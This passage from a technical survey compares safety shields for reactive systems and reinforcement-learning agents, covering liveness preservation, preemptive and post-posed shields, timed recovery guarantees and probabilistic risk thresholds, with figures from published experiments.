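That result is surprising, since a shield without the mode has more to do. The comparison may involve two versions of the program. The 2017 figures for pattern shields with a fail-safe mode are identical to those from 2015, as are the synthesis times for the six bus-arbiter combinations that have k-stabilizing shields. If these are the old measurements, some of the differences may come from changes to the program.

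Shields can be much smaller when designers set no limit on recovery time. For pattern 10 with the same deadline, Pandya and Wakankar's program took 0.009 seconds to build a 14-state shield that minimizes the number of bits changed at the current step. The program took 1.27 seconds on the bus-arbiter combination that took Könighofer and colleagues 45 seconds. These shields enforce the same safety rules, so controlling recovery seems to account for much of the other designs' size and computation time, although the newer program also minimizes its automata aggressively.

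### Keeping good things happening

Safety rules forbid bad events, while liveness properties require that good events eventually happen. A shield cannot usefully enforce liveness by itself. The good event could always still happen later, so a shield that intervenes only when necessary would never intervene. A more realistic aim is to preserve the liveness that the system already provides.

Ordinary shields can fail at this, as Könighofer and colleagues show with an arbiter that shares two resources. A safety rule requires the arbiter to grant exactly one resource immediately when a request arrives. It instead grants both at every request, and the shield removes the grant for resource 1 each time. Each deviation lasts one step, so the shield recovers as quickly as possible. But although the arbiter's own outputs grant both resources infinitely often, the shielded outputs never grant resource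 1. The definition of an admissible shield allows this, and a memoryless strategy makes it more likely because it makes the same choice whenever the same game state returns.

The 2017 paper proposes a repair that replaces the Büchi game with a Streett game. A Streett condition consists of pairs of state sets, E and F, and requires that if play visits E infinitely often, it also visits F infinitely often. The new game has two such pairs:

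- **Shielding.** E contains every state and F contains those where recovery is over, so recovery must keep ending, as in the Büchi game.
- **Liveness preservation.** If the system's outputs satisfy all the listed liveness properties, the shield's outputs must satisfy them too.

For the second pair, the program runs one copy of the liveness automata on the system's outputs and another on the shield's. Strategies for Streett games may use finite memory, so the shield can store which resource it granted last and alternate between resources.

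This construction is weaker than the paper's definition of a liveness-preserving shield, which protects every liveness property that the system satisfies. In the game, the shield has to preserve the liveness properties only if the system satisfies all of them. For example, if the arbiter never granted resource 2, the shield could withhold resource 1 as well. Könighofer and colleagues report no experiments with the method, so how much computation it takes is unknown.

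The theory is also incomplete for admissible shields. Faella's proof covers goals for which memoryless strategies are enough, which excludes Streett games. Combining both requirements in one game also means that if the shield cannot guarantee recovery from some state, it cannot guarantee a win there, even if it could have preserved liveness without the system's help. The admissible strategy then depends on the system's help to achieve both goals. If the system does not cooperate, the shield could therefore lose both quick recovery and liveness, although the safety rules would still hold.

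## How admissible shields relate to shielded reinforcement learning

The shields described so far act after the system has chosen an output. Humphrey and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by proposing to apply shields to safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and uses the resulting reward to improve its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Because the agent learns what actions do by trying them, it may take a dangerous action before learning to avoid it.

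In 2017, some of the same researchers published shields for human operators and for learning agents. Neither design has a recovery phase.

### A shield in front of the operator

In the second part of their 2017 paper, Könighofer and colleagues reused the drone map with 15 waypoints and six rules, but placed the shield before the human operator. The operator now chose each waypoint directly instead of through a planner. At every step, this "preemptive shield" removes the unsafe waypoints from the operator's options, and the drone flies to the remaining waypoint the operator picks.

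To synthesize the shield, the program computes the winning region W of the safety automaton. For each automaton state q and input x, the shield offers the set {a : δ(q, x, a) ∈ W}, which contains every waypoint that keeps the drone in the winning region. Once the operator picks a waypoint a, the shield moves to δ(q, x, a).

A preemptive shield prevents the operator from choosing a wrong output. There is only one state to track, and the operator's own choice led to it. The shield therefore doesn't have to infer what the operator intended or end a deviation, so the program can leave out the two monitors and the Büchi game that an admissible shield requires. For example, an operator whose drone has used up its two steps in the restricted zone cannot order it to stay there. The operator has to pick a way out, and makes the next choice knowing where the drone is.

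This works only if the decision-maker can accept a restricted list of options. It also covers fewer faults. The 2016 scenario included waypoints corrupted on their way to the autopilot, and a shield that acts before the operator chooses cannot correct those.

An operator may also want to know why an option has disappeared. The 2017 shield finds an "unsafe core", a minimal set of rules that is enough to make the action unsafe. It then shows how future inputs could force a violation of those rules. The researchers demonstrated this in a flight simulator with a drone at waypoint 11, inside the restricted zone. The connection rule left waypoints 3, 10, 11 and 12 as options. After the drone had spent two steps in the zone, the shield also removed 11 and 12 and displayed the reason. The researchers reported synthesis times but no trials with operators.

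For rules 1 and 6, the preemptive shield took 1.6 seconds to synthesize in 2017, compared with 690 seconds for the admissible shield in 2016. For rules 1, 2, 3 and 5, with only the first ground sensor, it took 12.48 seconds instead of 307. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from preemptive shielding, because the computers and the tasks also differed. The 2017 computer had a 4.0 GHz processor instead of a 2.6 GHz one, and twice the memory. The later program did not have to compute a recovery strategy, but it built an extra shield for every subset of the rules to find unsafe cores. This probably explains why the second set of rules took longer than the first despite its smaller automaton, because four rules have 15 non-empty subsets and two rules have three.

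### Shielding an agent while it learns

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The shield needs an abstraction of this process, but not the probabilities. The abstraction is an automaton that allows every sequence of actions and observations the environment can produce, and possibly others.

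One of their examples is a 100-liter hot-water tank. The agent controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and 0 to 1 liters flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The automaton for these rules has six safe states, and the abstraction has 100, one for each liter.

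The program combines the two automata into a safety game with 602 states, including one for a broken rule and one for an environment that departs from the abstraction. The environment chooses the next observation, and the agent chooses the action. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as a win for the agent. The guarantee therefore does not cover a tank that fills faster than the abstraction allows.

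Solving the game gives the winning region. In the tank example, the agent may not open the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. That could add 6 liters, and the automaton accepts no level above 99.

The same winning region yields two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, as in the drone study. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also send the post-posed shield a ranked list of actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses an action outside the list only if every action on it is unsafe. The version Alshiekh and colleagues published at AAAI in 2018 describes only the post-posed shield.

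When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent uses the reward to update its estimate for the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat the action it originally chose:

- **Punishment.** The agent assigns a negative reward to the unsafe action. It can learn to avoid the action without ever carrying it out, but the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.
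- **The same reward.** The agent credits the unsafe action with the reward that the replacement earned. It then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, because choosing it always produces a safe one.

In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. Ranking actions speeds up learning because the agent can update several at once. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can make four updates in one step.

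Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. The argument works only if the shield chooses replacements by a fixed rule. In general, the agent must also observe the shield's state, such as how long the valve has been open. An agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy needs no information about the shield.

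One of the 2017 experiments used a 15-by-9 grid where a robot had to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or another agent circling the center. The program built the shield in 0.6 seconds from an exact model of the grid. The researchers compared an unshielded learner with four shielded ones, which ranked one or three actions, with or without punishment for unsafe choices. Only the unshielded learner received negative rewards. Only the learner that ranked three actions without punishment found the shortest route, and the other shielded learners settled on worse ones. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, however, the shield enforced both safety rules but did not change the agent's performance.

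### What the decision-maker observes after a correction

The table compares an admissible shield with a post-posed shield for a learning agent.

| | Admissible shield | Post-posed shield for learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information used | Safety rules and the system's inputs and outputs | The same, plus an abstraction of the environment |
| Minimal interference | No deviation before a wrong output, then the fastest possible recovery | Replaces an action only if the action could make a violation unavoidable |
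| State on which the next decision rests | Possibly the state that the system's own output would have produced | The observed state after the executed action |
| Lasting mismatch | Possible, sometimes forever | None, if the agent observes the true state and acts on it |

Suppose a learning agent replaced the drone's planner. After the shield sends the drone to waypoint 15 instead of letting it stay at 12, the agent observes that the drone is at 15 and chooses the next waypoint from there. The 2016 planner kept planning as if the drone were still at 12.

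The post-posed learning shield also keeps a simpler record than an admissible shield, because it tracks only the result of executed actions, not what the agent may have intended. If it were attached to the old planner, it would treat an order to fly directly from 15 to 13 as a new unsafe action, whereas an admissible shield treats that order as possibly correct and counts its own deviation as part of the recovery phase.

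A poor correction can set an agent back even when it receives feedback. Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield choose an "arbitrary but fixed" safe replacement, which could take the agent a long way from its goal. The agent would know where it was, but might need many steps to get back. The mismatch could also return if an agent carried out a plan of several steps without checking the state. Such an agent would be in much the same position as the drone's planner, and an admissible choice of replacement could help it. The convergence argument does not seem to rule out such a choice, provided that the agent can observe the state on which the choice depends, because an admissible strategy is also a fixed rule.

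### Recovery guarantees in continuous time

Three years later, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) brought recovery back into shielding in *It's Time to Play Safe*, with learning agents in mind. Their shields enforce rules about real-valued time, such as requiring a light to stay on for between 1 and 5 time units. A system can break such a rule by doing nothing, so a timed post-shield may also act at the last moment before further delay would take the system out of the winning region. It cannot wait to check whether the system would have met the deadline.

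Some of these shields guarantee that recovery will end, either eventually or within a fixed time T. The guarantee assumes the system makes a single transient error and otherwise behaves correctly. It also assumes the designer anticipated the error in a fault model, which consists of two copies of the specification joined by the error. The error might put the system in an unexpected location of the automaton, reset the wrong clock, or swap the values of two clocks.

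After an error, the shield runs all the fault models in parallel and discards those that the system's later behavior contradicts. Recovery ends when the remaining models have the same location and clock values as the shield. The remaining models resemble the set of possible states that an admissible shield tracks, but they cover only errors in the designer's list. Covering every error of a given type can require exponentially many models. No guarantee is possible for some specifications, for example if an error changes a clock that the system never resets.

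Bloem and colleagues treat the system as an adversary in these cases and do not use the admissible criterion. They leave systems between adversarial and cooperative to future work. Their experiment uses the basic timed post-shields, which have no recovery guarantee, so it does not test recovery.

In that experiment, an agent controlled the cars following a leader whose acceleration changed at random. It earned more reward for keeping the cars close together, but a gap of 5 meters or less counted as a crash. The researchers trained a separate controller for each number of cars and tested it in 1,000 simulations of up to 2,000 time units. (One caption gives 10,000 simulations, but the reported average times before a crash fit only 1,000.)

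| Cars | Crashes without shield | Reward without shield | Reward, shield in use only | Reward, shield in training and use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

The shields prevented every crash, but for every number of cars, the agent earned more when it received the shield only after training than when it trained with it. The leader rarely accelerated to full speed and then braked to a halt. Agents training without the shield could exploit this, while the shield had to guard against that sequence however unlikely it was. Bloem and colleagues said they needed more experiments to explain the effect on the trained agents.

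### Accepting some risk

A worst-case shield can be too strict, or impossible to build, when any action might lead to an accident. In their 2025 review for *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields for such cases. Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within h steps that any policy can achieve. It is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other state when h = 0. In all other cases,

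x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The shield allows an action if the agent could still keep this risk at or below a threshold ε afterwards. The designer usually limits the number of steps, because an event with even a small probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

The threshold limits only the risk that remains if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on, so the total risk the agent takes can exceed it. In an example from the review, action A is safe and action B leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and a horizon of four steps, the shield allows B at every step because the agent could always choose A afterwards. An agent that chooses B four times reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that kept track of the risks already taken could prevent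 this, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

Unlike a probabilistic shield, which allows some risk of a safety violation, an admissible shield guarantees safety within its model. It relaxes only the guarantee of quick recovery.

The review describes a simulated drone that had to deliver a package without hitting a building, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. The researchers tested shields with a horizon of 20 steps and risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew all the way around the buildings and earned less reward. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from them than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with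 a threshold of 0.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this work for small grid worlds. A single call in a Python training script generates the formal model, so the user does not have to write or inspect it. In one test, the agent had to cross a slippery area without falling into lava. In another, it had to avoid an adversary that the shield assumed would behave in the worst possible way. The experiments compared shielded training at several risk thresholds with unshielded training, averaging five runs for each. The learning algorithm accepts a list of allowed actions, so the agent chooses from safe options and there is no overwritten action to recover from.

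### Best effort in current shields

None of these shields for reinforcement learning chooses a replacement action by how soon the agent could regain control. The 2025 review suggests either an action similar to the agent's choice or the next safe action in the agent's ranking. Both options keep the current correction small without considering its later effects, as does a burst-error shield that changes as few bits as possible. The review does not mention admissible shields or a recovery phase. It advises assigning the reward to the executed action rather than the agent's original choice, because post-shielding can otherwise obscure which action earned the reward.

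The review describes best-effort behavior for safety. If the agent enters a state with no sufficiently safe action, the shield can fall back on a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or allow only the safest action available. An admissible shield has neither option because its definition requires the specification to hold at all times. If no strategy can satisfy the specification from the start, the designer has to weaken it before building any shield with an absolute guarantee.

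*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, a 2025 conference paper, extends shields beyond rules built only from true-or-false statements. For liveness, Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that only keeps the agent out of states from which it cannot reach the goal. For example, the shield can stop a drone from draining its battery too far from its destination, but cannot make it fly there. The drone will eventually arrive if it keeps trying random actions some of the time, as many learning agents do. This approach depends on that continued exploration, whereas the 2017 Streett-game method preserves liveness that the system already provides.
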